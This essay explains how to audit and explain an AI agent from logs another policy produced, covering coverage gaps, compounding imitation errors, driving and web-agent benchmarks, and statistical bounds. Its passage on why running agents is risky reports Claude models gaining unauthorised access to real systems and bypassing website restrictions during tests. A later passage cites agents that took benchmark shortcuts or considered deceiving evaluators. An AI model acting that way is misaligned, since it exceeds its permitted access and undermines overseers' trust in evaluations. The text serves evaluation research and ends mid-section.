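# Explaining an agent's behaviour from data it did not generate

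## Agents, logs and the problem of describing one agent from another's records

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in its situation and chooses what to do next. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that recommends drug doses, and a language model that answers customers and issues their refunds. People who build, buy or regulate agents want to know why a particular one acts as it does and how often it goes wrong, and they usually look in records of past behaviour. Those records often come from someone or something else, such as the previous version of the software, the staff who did the job before, or the same system halfway through its training. An explanation based on these records can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about the current agent.

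Describing one agent from another's records draws on two lines of research. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make agents that have learned by trial and reward understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on it. Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one decision rule to estimate how well a new rule would perform. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) recommends it especially where a controlled experiment with the new rule would be impractical or unethical.

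### The basic terms

Take a delivery robot that carries parcels between two buildings. It can go through an indoor corridor or across an open yard.

A *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, such as being at the junction by the loading door with one parcel aboard. An *action* is something the robot can do there, such as turning into the corridor. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and outcomes over one run, such as a single delivery that includes a near-miss with a pedestrian. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each action a probability in each state. At the junction, for example, it might give the corridor a probability of 0.9 and the yard 0.1. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

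*Occupancy* is how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action, as a share of all its visits. If the robot spends 30 of every 100 time steps in the yard, its occupancy of the yard is 0.3. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use a version that gives early steps more weight than late ones:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

Here P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor in front makes the shares add up to one. Occupancy is easy to confuse with the policy, which fixes what the robot does if it reaches a forklift crossing, while occupancy measures how often it gets there. Changing the rule at one junction changes the occupancy of everything downstream, even where the robot handles forklifts exactly as before.

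*Logs* are recorded trajectories. The *logging policy*, often called the behaviour policy in the literature, is the policy that produced them, such as last year's software for a delivery robot. The *deployed policy*, usually called the target policy, is the one somebody wants to explain or audit, such as this year's software. It may already be in use or about to be. Data is *on-policy* if it came from the policy under study and *off-policy* if it came from any other. If the question is about this year's software, this year's deliveries are on-policy and last year's are off-policy. The label depends on the question, so last year's log is on-policy for anyone studying last year's software.

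Off-policy data can be informative because two agents in the same environment share much of what determines their trajectories. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability for the action taken and the environment's probability for the state that follows. If a new policy acts in the same environment, only the policy's factors change.

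### Explanations and audits

An explanation is an account of what an agent does and why. Saulières sorts explanation methods by what they explain: the whole policy ("it prefers the yard except in rain"), a particular sequence of interactions (such as a delivery that went wrong), or a single action in a single situation (why did it turn left here?). Some policies are readable by design because they are short sets of rules or decision trees. For the rest, somebody has to build the explanation after training, using records.

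An audit is an evaluation that others can rely on. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as systematic, independent and based on evidence, and typically as a check of compliance with standards or regulations fixed beforehand. Li and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean a numerical measurement of how well an agent would perform under its intended deployment conditions. For the robot, that could be its rate of near-misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audit reports state their scope and level of assurance, and an auditor who worked from another agent's logs should disclose this under both.

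*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation closely, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

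One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to check whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), an observer sees a model's answer, with and without its explanation, and then predicts the model's output on a slightly altered input. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions, but this remains a proxy for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since nobody observes a model's decision process directly and different tests can give different results.

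Explanations can be far more fluent than faithful. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three policies for an open-world game, one rewarded for diamonds, one rewarded for hoarding items and one penalised for attacking monsters. Language models then explained the policies' decisions. To score faithfulness, an evaluating model drew five predictions from each explanation about how the policy would act if the game state were edited, and the researchers tested them by running the policy on the edited states. Explanations from a language model with no checking step scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness. When the system broke its draft into separate claims and tested them on the policy before answering, faithfulness rose to 0.46. This score is useful for comparing methods, but it does not measure the proportion of true sentences in an explanation.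 Even with checking, more than half of the predictions drawn from the explanations were wrong. The improvement also came from querying the policy being explained, which a person who has only another agent's logs cannot do.

An explanation of an agent that did not produce the data is faithful if it is true of what the deployed policy does and why. With off-policy data, an explanation can fail by being faithful to the logging policy instead, which the usual definition does not bring out. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can differ between regions of the input space. This suits logs well, because an explanation may be sound in the corridor, where there are thousands of recorded trips, but worthless in the yard.

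### Where the records come from

The most natural source of records is an earlier version of the same system. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, forecasts how often an unreleased chatbot will misbehave by having it write the next reply in conversations that users held with an earlier model.

Data can also come from human operators, especially in medicine. *Smart Imitator* uses clinicians' recorded decisions on sepsis and type 2 diabetes to judge learned treatment policies without trying them on patients. But human records can omit information that the person acted on. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a driver who brakes partly because of the tail light of the car in front. A log of only positions and speeds would omit the tail light. Similarly, a coach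 who does not know that a player is injured cannot tell why the player decided not to shoot. The delivery robot could face the same problem. If human drivers crossed the yard only after seeing that it was empty, and the log did not record that check, the yard would look safer than it is for a robot that does not look first.

Records may also come from unrelated agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a pool of trajectories from other language models, checked to ensure that none came from the exact version under evaluation. Other models' records may not reliably show how the evaluated model behaves. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) assembled 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks and found stable differences in behaviour between the underlying models, after controlling for the task and for the harness, the software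 that connects a model to its tools.

Finally, the records may come from earlier versions of the agent itself. Many reinforcement-learning methods keep a replay buffer, a store of experience to which, as Levine and colleagues describe it, each successive policy adds. An early policy may have visited states that the finished one avoids, so an agent's training history can misrepresent how it behaves now. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) consider how to compute explanations from off-policy data, which was gathered by agents that acted differently from the one being explained.

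*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) explains the decisions of a simulated driving agent using its training log, part of which came from a rule-based teacher. The 140 situations to be explained came from failed drives by altered copies of the agent, which had learned without its bad experiences or without the penalties for them. The trained agent itself passed through only 38 of these situations. Its recorded preferences in the other 102 are real, but they concern situations it did not encounter on those drives.

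Researchers sometimes have to rely on another agent's records because the new agent is unreleased and so has no users or traffic. Sometimes running the new agent is too expensive. Li and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which would need long road tests across varied traffic and terrain after every update. Running the agent can also be dangerous. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, under test without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it tightened the rules. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations, after Claude had submitted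 real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

Data the agent did not generate is also useful because explaining an action can require information about the alternatives. Explaining why an agent took the corridor rather than the yard requires information about the yard, and an agent that always takes the corridor generates none. On-policy data is the better guide to what an agent does, but it can be a poor guide to what it could have done instead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) therefore learns the expected outcomes of all actions from a more exploratory policy than the one it explains. Similarly, *Know your Trajectory* (2025) reports that its method explained good behaviour best from a mixed buffer of successes and failures, and was less useful for a fully trained agent whose runs were nearly all alike.

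### Wrong proportions and missing situations

Now give the delivery robot some numbers. The logging policy takes the corridor on 90% of trips and the yard on 10%. The deployed policy takes the corridor on 20% and the yard on 80%. Near-misses occur on 1% of corridor trips and 10% of yard trips, whichever policy is driving. The overall rate is each route's share of trips times its near-miss rate, added up:

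- Logging policy: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.9% + 1.0% = 1.9%
- Deployed policy: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 0.2% + 8.0% = 8.2%

In a thousand trips each, the counts come out as follows.

| Route | Logged trips | Near-misses | Deployed trips | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 900 | 9 | 200 | 2 |
| Yard | 100 | 10 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19 | 1,000 | 82 |

An auditor who calculates the rate directly from the logs reports 1.9%, less than a quarter of the deployed robot's rate. The records are accurate and the sum is correct, but the logs describe last year's robot.

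The logs give the wrong explanation of the deployed robot's near-misses as well as the wrong rate. Only 2 of the deployed robot's 82 near-misses happen in the corridor, compared with 9 of the 19 in the logs. An engineer working from the logs might reasonably conclude that the two routes contribute about equally to the danger and split the safety budget between them. The claim that the yard is ten times as risky per trip holds for both robots, because it concerns the routes and not how often each robot takes them.

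The problem so far is *distribution mismatch*, meaning that the logs contain everything the deployed robot does, but in the wrong proportions. The hundred recorded yard trips already show the yard's 10% rate, so someone who knows that the deployed robot goes there 80% of the time can correct the overall rate by giving the yard 80% of the weight, which is essentially what importance weights do.

More data from the same logging policy cannot close a *coverage gap*. Suppose the logging policy had never entered the yard. The logs would then show a near-miss rate of 1%, all of it from the corridor, and the deployed robot's rate would be 0.2 × 1% plus 0.8 times the unknown rate in the yard. If that unknown rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, the robot's rate lies between 0.2% and 80.2%, and a million more corridor trips would not narrow the range. Li and colleagues make the general point that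 if the logging policy never visits a state-action pair, only further assumptions or new runs can fill the gap.

Thinly recorded situations fall between the two. Under the 90/10 policy, a log of twenty trips has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of including no yard trip. That gap arises by chance, and a longer log will close it. Li and colleagues use "audit blind spots" for regions that the deployed policy visits often and the logs cover poorly, so a blind spot may be either kind of gap, and it is worth finding out which. There can also be gaps within a category. If all hundred yard trips took place in daylight and the deployed robot works at night, the "yard" column looks well filled, and measures of coverage will miss the gap unless the description of the state includes the time of day.

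Both problems occur in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a clinical study that learned a policy for prescribing herbal treatment from past patients' records. For treatments that doctors had rarely or never given, the estimated benefit rested on a model's prediction, with little or no direct evidence. The study therefore restricted the policy to levels of treatment intensity that occurred in the records. The policy could still prescribe those levels in different proportions from the doctors, and the study acknowledges that some shift between historical practice and the learned policy may remain. It treats the policy as a source of hypotheses to be tested on new patients before routine use.

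## Stating what is claimed and what access it needs

An audit report on the delivery robot might state that this year's software does not slow down for forklifts because it puts punctuality first. That sentence can carry five different claims:

- Action: at a particular forklift crossing in last year's log, this year's software would keep its speed.
- Frequency: in deployment, it keeps its speed at one crossing in twenty.
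- Consequence: keeping its speed leads to more near-misses than slowing down would.
- Reason: it keeps its speed because it responds to the delivery deadline and ignores the forklift's distance.
- Origin: it learned the habit from recordings of human drivers, made in weeks when no forklifts were running.

An auditor's access determines which of these claims they can establish. Some auditors have only logs, and some of those logs also contain the probability that the logging policy gave to each action. With query access, an auditor can present a situation to the deployed policy and see which action it chooses, or how probable it makes each action. An auditor who can run the policy can let it act and watch what happens next. Each column of the table includes the access in the columns to its left, and "yes" means that the access is enough to settle the claim, apart from sampling error.

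| Claim | Logs alone | Logs with action probabilities | Policy that can be queried | Policy that can be run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in a recorded situation | No. The logs show the logging policy's choice. | No. The probabilities also belong to the logging policy. | Yes, if the record contains everything the agent would have seen. | Yes, on the same condition. |
| Frequency in deployment | No. The logs give the logging policy's frequency. | No. Reweighting also needs the deployed policy's probabilities. | Partly. Reweighting gives an estimate where the logs have coverage. | Yes, if the test conditions match deployment. |
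| Consequence | Partly. The logs show what followed each action, but something unrecorded may have influenced both the choice and the outcome. | Partly. Known probabilities can remove that bias from immediate outcomes. Later outcomes still depend on the logging policy's later choices. | Partly. Reweighting can allow for the deployed policy's later choices, where the logs have coverage. | Yes, by trying the action and its alternatives, if the test environment responds as the real one does. |
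| Reason (features or aims) | No. Patterns in the logs reflect the logging policy's reasons. | No. The probabilities only describe the logging policy in more detail. | Partly. Changing one input at a time shows which features alter the choice, but several aims may fit the same choices. | Partly. New situations can rule out some aims, but rarely all but one. |
| Origin in training data | No. Even if the logs are the training data, they do not show which records mattered. | No, for the same reason. | No. Different training data can produce the same behaviour. | No. This takes the training data, plus retraining or access to the model's internals. |

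An auditor can change some of the noes to yeses by assuming that the old and new policies are alike in the relevant respect. The claim then depends on that assumption, which the audit report should state.

Recorded probabilities are most useful for claims about consequences. Human drivers' choices can depend on unrecorded checks, which can make the yard look safer than it is. But if last year's software chose the yard by a random draw with a known probability, no such check could have influenced the choice, so the auditor can compare the two routes fairly.

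Aims are harder to establish than features. A robot whose aim is to save time and one whose aim is to save battery may both choose the yard in every recorded situation. Telling them apart requires a situation where the quicker route uses more power, and the logs may not contain one.

### What querying leaves open

Auditors often have the old logs and can query the new policy, but cannot yet run it. Suppose an auditor presents every recorded junction to this year's software, and each time it chooses the yard with probability 0.8. The auditor then knows how the robot behaves at those junctions. The equivalent for a chatbot is replay, in which the new model writes the next response to a recorded conversation.

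The auditor cannot tell from the answers where the robot would go next. If last year's robot never entered the yard, the auditor has no recorded yard situations to present to the new one. The auditor could invent some, but which ones the new robot would meet depends on its earlier actions and on how forklifts and pedestrians respond. Even a log that looks complete has this problem. If the auditor asks what the new robot would do at step 7, the log's step 8 still shows what followed the old robot's action, even if the new robot chose a different one. Levine and colleagues call questions about courses of action that differ from the recorded ones counterfactual queries, and see them as the core difficulty of learning from fixed data.

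A common summary of the answers is the agreement rate, the share of recorded situations in which the new policy chooses the recorded action. But disagreement may be harmless, because many situations have more than one good action. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate apps and websites, gives an example with two valid actions, only one of them in the recording. One policy takes the recorded action with probability 0.2 and the other valid action with probability 0.7, so it succeeds 90% of the time. Another policy takes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, so it agrees with the recording twice as often but succeeds only 50% of the time.

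A high agreement rate can also hide serious failures, because one wrong action may take the agent into situations missing from the logs.

### How small disagreements compound

The standard result comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded choices. Suppose the expert's runs last T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). Let e be the chance that the new policy disagrees with the expert at a step, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. The argument then runs as follows:

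1. Until their first disagreement, the two policies take the same actions and meet the same situations with the same probabilities, so the error rate from the logs applies.
2. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is eT.
3. After a disagreement, the new policy may be in situations that the expert never visited, about which e gives no information. In the worst case it fails at every remaining step, at a cost of up to T.
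4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T = eT².

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, since the cost does grow quadratically in some problems.

Suppose a delivery takes 100 steering decisions and a new policy agrees with the old one in 99.9% of recorded situations, so that e is 0.001. If the robot returns to its usual path immediately after every slip, it makes an average of 0.1 wrong decisions per delivery. If the first slip instead ruins every step from then on, the expected number of ruined steps is the sum of 1 − 0.999ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, or about 4.9. The bound gives 10. With the same agreement rate on a delivery twice as long, the average with immediate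 recovery doubles to 0.2, while the average without recovery almost quadruples to 18.8.

Ross and colleagues also show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of letting the expert carry on from there, the extra cost is at most uTe, which grows only in proportion to T. But e must now be the error rate in the situations that the new policy itself visits, and a fixed log from another policy does not provide that rate.

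*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that training with the commonly used logarithmic loss can make the bound on lost performance grow linearly with T, rather than quadratically, when the expert is deterministic and one policy serves for every step. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the normalised gap to the expert. This helps people training policies, but an auditor who has measured only a per-step disagreement rate must still use the quadratic bound, which the paper confirms is tight.

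The auditor can often get a tighter bound by counting whole runs instead of single steps. If both policies are deterministic and the new one matches the expert at every step in 99% of the expert's runs, it will deviate from what the expert would do in about 1% of its own runs. The expected extra cost is then at most 1% of T, however many disagreements those runs contain.

With continuous actions such as steering angles, errors can grow faster than quadratically with the length of the run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the growth can be exponential for broad classes of imitation methods, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long.

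### Driving on fixed logs and in control

Driving researchers have directly measured the gap between how systems score on recorded drives (open-loop testing) and how the same systems perform when they drive in a simulator (closed-loop testing).

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a simulated car. They compared each model's steering error on recorded expert drives with its success rate in 25 navigation trials. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between low error and success was only 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car pointing the wrong way. Two of the models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, usually because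 it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

Five years later, the two kinds of score ranked two planners in opposite orders. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) scored planners from 0 to 100 on 1,118 scenarios from real driving. A rule-based planner designed more than twenty years earlier scored 38 for predicting the human driver's path and 77 for controlling the car among reactive traffic. A simple learned planner scored 86 for prediction and 54 for control. In one scenario, the rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human, which was safe but lowered its prediction score. The learned planner predicted the human's lane, but when it controlled the car, it extrapolated its own small errors until it left the road.

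Researchers have since looked for better ways to score a fixed log. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of driving models on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. Two error measures that did well in the 2018 study correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score combining distance completed and infractions. Weighting errors more heavily where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. The advantage was less consistent on a small real car, where unweighted error tracked the driving score better on longer routes.

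*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from comparing published scores on two benchmarks. NAVSIM takes a recorded moment, simulates the system's plan for the next four seconds while other traffic follows its recorded course, and checks the plan for collisions, road-keeping and progress. In Bench2Drive, the system controls the car on 220 short routes. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. The older measure, distance from the human's path, showed no significant correlation with driving performance in a set of seven systems. Some ranks still changed between the benchmarks. For example, a cautious system called SafeDrive fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. Eight systems is a small sample, and the same model's Bench2Drive score can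 vary by about five points between runs.

A score that ranks driving systems well can still be a poor measure of how well any of them drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators. The four models with NAVSIM scores planned turns successfully on NAVSIM's recorded frames 86–95% of the time under a strict rule. When the six models drove in the simulators, they passed 36% of turns on average, even under a more lenient rule. The best result for any model on any simulator was 68%, while replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

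Every NAVSIM test position lies on or near a human driver's path, so a model's own mistakes never take it far from that path during the test. Gao and colleagues found that, at recorded positions inside junctions, the plan of a model called garage left a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of frames. At positions the model had reached by its own driving, its plan left the corridor on 12% of frames. The bound's e was therefore at least four times as high in the model's own situations as in the logged ones.

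Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they had otherwise passed, but only when the car pointed to one side. Correcting the plans for the car's heading error fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections of the same size with a random sign fixed 3. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between scores, because they show that small heading errors cause some of the failures.

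Controlling a car in a simulator does not show that a model can control one on a road. The model WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another, so an auditor who reports a closed-loop score needs to name the environment. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real logs and one in an environment that reacts to the car.

### Recorded and live scores for web agents

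Fixed logs can also make an agent look worse than it is. Mind2Web is a collection of tasks that people carried out on 137 websites. According to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), an agent fails a task if it deviates at all from the recorded steps. Yet *MobiBench* (2025) found an average of 2.95 valid actions at each step of tasks on mobile phones. If every step had three valid actions, an agent that chose among them at random would complete a five-step task every time but match the recording only once in 243 attempts on average.

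Live agents can also correct their mistakes, while a single wrong step on a recording fails the whole task. *UItron* (2025) suggests this as a reason why live results can differ from recorded ones. Failing a task for one wrong step also magnifies small differences between agents. If errors are independent, an agent that matches 95% of steps will complete about 60% of ten-step recordings, and one that matches 90% will complete about 35%.

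Live websites add difficulties, so an agent that scores well on recordings may not score well on live sites. *WebCanvas* (2024) turned 542 Mind2Web tasks into live tests that check for key intermediate results instead of an exact path. The best agent completed 23.1%, and some models that were competitive on recordings were not competitive live. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), human evaluators judged agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites and found that most completed only about 30%. The best score on the same test in the later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%. These figures describe models that have since been replaced, and they do not measure the gap between recorded and live performance, because the live tests changed both the tasks and the scoring rule. The recorded score can be too high or too low, so an auditor cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

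### Reading the logs behind a score

The pass rate from a live test measures how often an agent succeeds, but not how it does so. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should also examine the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. An agent may pass because it found the answer online, or fail because a tool was broken. It may also do something harmful on the way to a correct result. They cite cybersecurity agents that found solutions to challenges in blog posts, and customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

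Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents with simulated customers. From the logs, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how reliably leading agents succeeded over five attempts. They also found failures that the pass rate did not show and that would likely be serious in deployment.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be needed with better benchmarks, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut and some differences do not show in the outcome, such as whether an agent considered deceiving its evaluators before it answered honestly. They accept that the methods are imperfect and do not claim that log analysis is sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation.

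Log analysis does not establish how often a behaviour occurs in deployment, even when the logs come from the right agent. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a database proves that it can do so under the test's conditions. The rate among real users may be higher or lower because their mix of requests is different. A benchmark that never gives the agent access to a database cannot reveal the problem. An incident in an earlier version's log is only a lead to check in the deployed version. The auditor can put the deployed version in the situation just before the deletion and see whether it makes the same choice, but would still not know how often that version gets into such a situation.

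## Checking whether the logs cover what the deployed agent does

An auditor can use last year's trips to describe this year's robot only if last year's robot sometimes did what this year's does. Formally, the *support condition* requires every situation and action that the deployed policy can reach to have a positive probability under the logging policy. The logging policy may also cover situations and actions that the deployed policy never reaches. If last year's robot also delivered to a building that this year's never visits, those trips are useless to the audit but do not distort its results.

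An auditor can often check the condition one decision at a time. Suppose both robots start from the same places and work in the same environment, and that in every situation last year's robot could reach, it gave a nonzero probability to every action this year's robot might take there. Then last year's robot could have made any first move that this year's robot makes, reached the same second situation, made the same second move, and so on. Every possible run of this year's robot was therefore possible for last year's. But if last year's robot was deterministic, it had only one possible action in each situation, and the condition fails as soon as this year's robot chooses a different one.

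A violation is a coverage gap, which more logs from the same policy cannot close. Suppose two sites differ only at the loading dock, where a robot has a near-miss on every trip into the dock at one site and on none at the other. If the logging policy never enters the dock, the logs have the same distribution at both sites, so no analysis can tell which site they came from, however many trips they record.

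Even if the condition holds, a log of realistic size can miss a rare situation by chance, so the auditor also needs to measure how good the coverage is.

### How much the logs are worth

Li and colleagues measure the mismatch between the logs and the deployed policy as follows:

mismatch = Σ (deployed share)² ÷ (logged share)

The sum runs over everything the deployed policy does, which could mean routes or pairs of state and action. It equals 1 when the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows without limit as the logged share of something the deployed policy does approaches zero. (The excess over 1 is the chi-squared divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are.) For the two-route robot, the sum comes to 6.44:

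| Route | Logged share | Deployed share | Importance weight | Contribution to mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Yard | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 6.40 |

The *effective sample size* is the number of records divided by the mismatch. Here, 10,000 logged trips are about as informative as 1,550 of the deployed robot's own trips (10,000 ÷ 6.44).

Dividing by the mismatch follows from the variance of a weighted average. If outcomes vary about equally everywhere, an average of n weighted records has a variance of roughly v × (average squared weight) ÷ n, where v is the variance of a single outcome. An average of m on-policy records has a variance of v ÷ m. The two are equal when m is n divided by the average squared weight across the logs, which is the mismatch. Li and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error of one such weighted estimate has an upper limit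 proportional to the mismatch divided by n.

The effective sample size applies to averages over everything the robot does. A claim about the yard alone is based on the 1,000 yard trips in the log, and a claim about the corridor alone is based on the other 9,000 trips.

Researchers often calculate the effective sample size from the records' weights, dividing the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. Sun and Tang (2025) use this formula in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The formula also gives 1,550 for the robot, but it uses only the logged records, so it can completely miss a coverage gap.

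Suppose the deployed robot now takes the corridor on 20% of trips, the yard on 75% and a loading dock that the old robot never entered on 5%. The true mismatch is infinite, because the dock's logged share is zero. But the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,590, slightly higher than before, because the yard's weight has fallen from 8 to 7.5. The average weight is a more useful warning sign. It should be about 1, but here it is about 0.95, because the logs contain no trips like the 5% that the deployed robot makes to the dock. The auditor has to check this average before rescaling the weights, and will still miss small gaps, because with 10,000 trips chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.02.

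### Ranges for situations missing from the logs

Logs with a gap can still be useful. In the example with the dock, the corridor contributes 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% to the near-miss rate and the yard contributes 0.75 × 10% = 7.5%. The dock contributes 0% if none of the trips there involve a near-miss and 5% if all of them do. The deployed robot's rate is therefore between 7.7% and 12.7%. Statisticians call limits of this kind Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

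Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the dock. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, mainly study smoothness assumptions, under which similar situations must have similar average outcomes. For the robot, suppose an auditor scores each area for crowding from 0 to 1, giving the corridor 0.1, the yard 0.4 and the dock 0.5, and assumes that the near-miss rate changes by at most 5 percentage points for each 0.1 difference in score. The dock's score is 0.1 from the yard's, so its rate must be within 5 points of the yard's 10%, or between 5% and 15%. The overall rate is then between 7.95% and 8.45%, a range of half a point instead of five.

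The dock may differ from the yard in some way other than crowding. If lorries reverse into it and its true near-miss rate is 40%, the robot's overall rate is 9.7%, well outside the range, and we could not detect the error from the logs. The logs can show only that an assumed limit is too strict. The corridor and the yard differ by 9 points over three tenths of the scale, so the limit must be at least 3 points per tenth. But outcomes may change much faster where there are no records, as Khan and colleagues point out.

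A test of the method used clicks on news articles on Yahoo's front page. The logging policy never showed certain articles to certain users, and the test used its data to evaluate policies that did. Between 4% and 17% of the data points involved these missing pairings of user and article. Under one smoothness limit, the method's ranges for policy performance were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. A model that predicted the missing clicks overestimated how well the policies would do.

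A second test, on a data set about yeast, shows that a limit is not necessarily right just because the data have not yet contradicted it. The fitted outcomes stayed within one limit in 99.5% of trials with 5,000 records, but in only 10.6% of trials with 10,000.

Khan and colleagues suggest working backwards from the decision to the assumption it requires, rather than committing to a limit in advance. If the robot's operator will accept an overall near-miss rate of up to 9%, the dock's rate can be as high as 26%. It will not exceed 26% as long as the rate changes by no more than 16 percentage points per tenth of the scale, about five times the steepest change in the logs. People who know the dock can judge whether this is plausible. An auditor who assumes only that more crowded areas are at least as dangerous as less crowded ones gets a range of 8.2% to 12.7% for the overall rate, which rules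 out the most favourable cases but not the worst.

### When the logs contain no incidents

Auditors often care most about events that have never happened. Suppose none of the 10,000 logged trips ended in a collision. If the logging policy's collision rate is p, the chance of seeing no collisions is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The auditor can therefore give 0.03% as a 95% upper bound on p. Dividing 3 by the number of trips gives approximately the same bound.

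The bound for the new robot has to allow for all the danger being on the route it uses more often. In the original two-route example, the new robot uses the yard 8 times as often as the old one, and no route has a larger weight. Its collision rate can therefore be at most 8 times the old robot's, which gives an upper bound of about 0.24%. Counting only yard trips gives the same figure, because a thousand yard trips without a collision put the yard's rate below about 0.3%, and the new robot takes that route 80% of the time.

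By this calculation, 10,000 clean trips by the old robot provide as much evidence as 1,250 clean trips by the new one. That is fewer than the effective sample size of 1,550, because a rare danger may occur only in situations where the weight is largest.

The 0.24% figure holds only if the trips are independent, the log includes every collision, the environment has not changed, and a trip by a given route is equally dangerous whichever robot makes it. The largest weight must also be 8, which is doubtful if "the yard" covers very different conditions.

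The logs can't bound the collision rate in situations they don't cover. If 5% of the new robot's trips are to the unlogged dock, the bound for the corridor and yard is 7.5 × 0.03%, or about 0.22%. But every trip to the dock might end in a collision, so the overall bound is about 5.2%, and it stays above 5% however many clean logs there are. If nobody knows how often the new robot will enter the dock, the logs give no useful overall bound. Similarly, if a chatbot has just gained the ability to delete files, its predecessor's clean record contains no evidence about how it will use that ability.

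### Situations described by numbers or text

Counting trips by route is easy, but a real robot's state includes continuous quantities such as speed and distance, and a chatbot's state is a whole conversation. Almost no exact situation occurs twice, so the auditor has to decide which situations are similar enough to count as the same. There are three common ways to do this.

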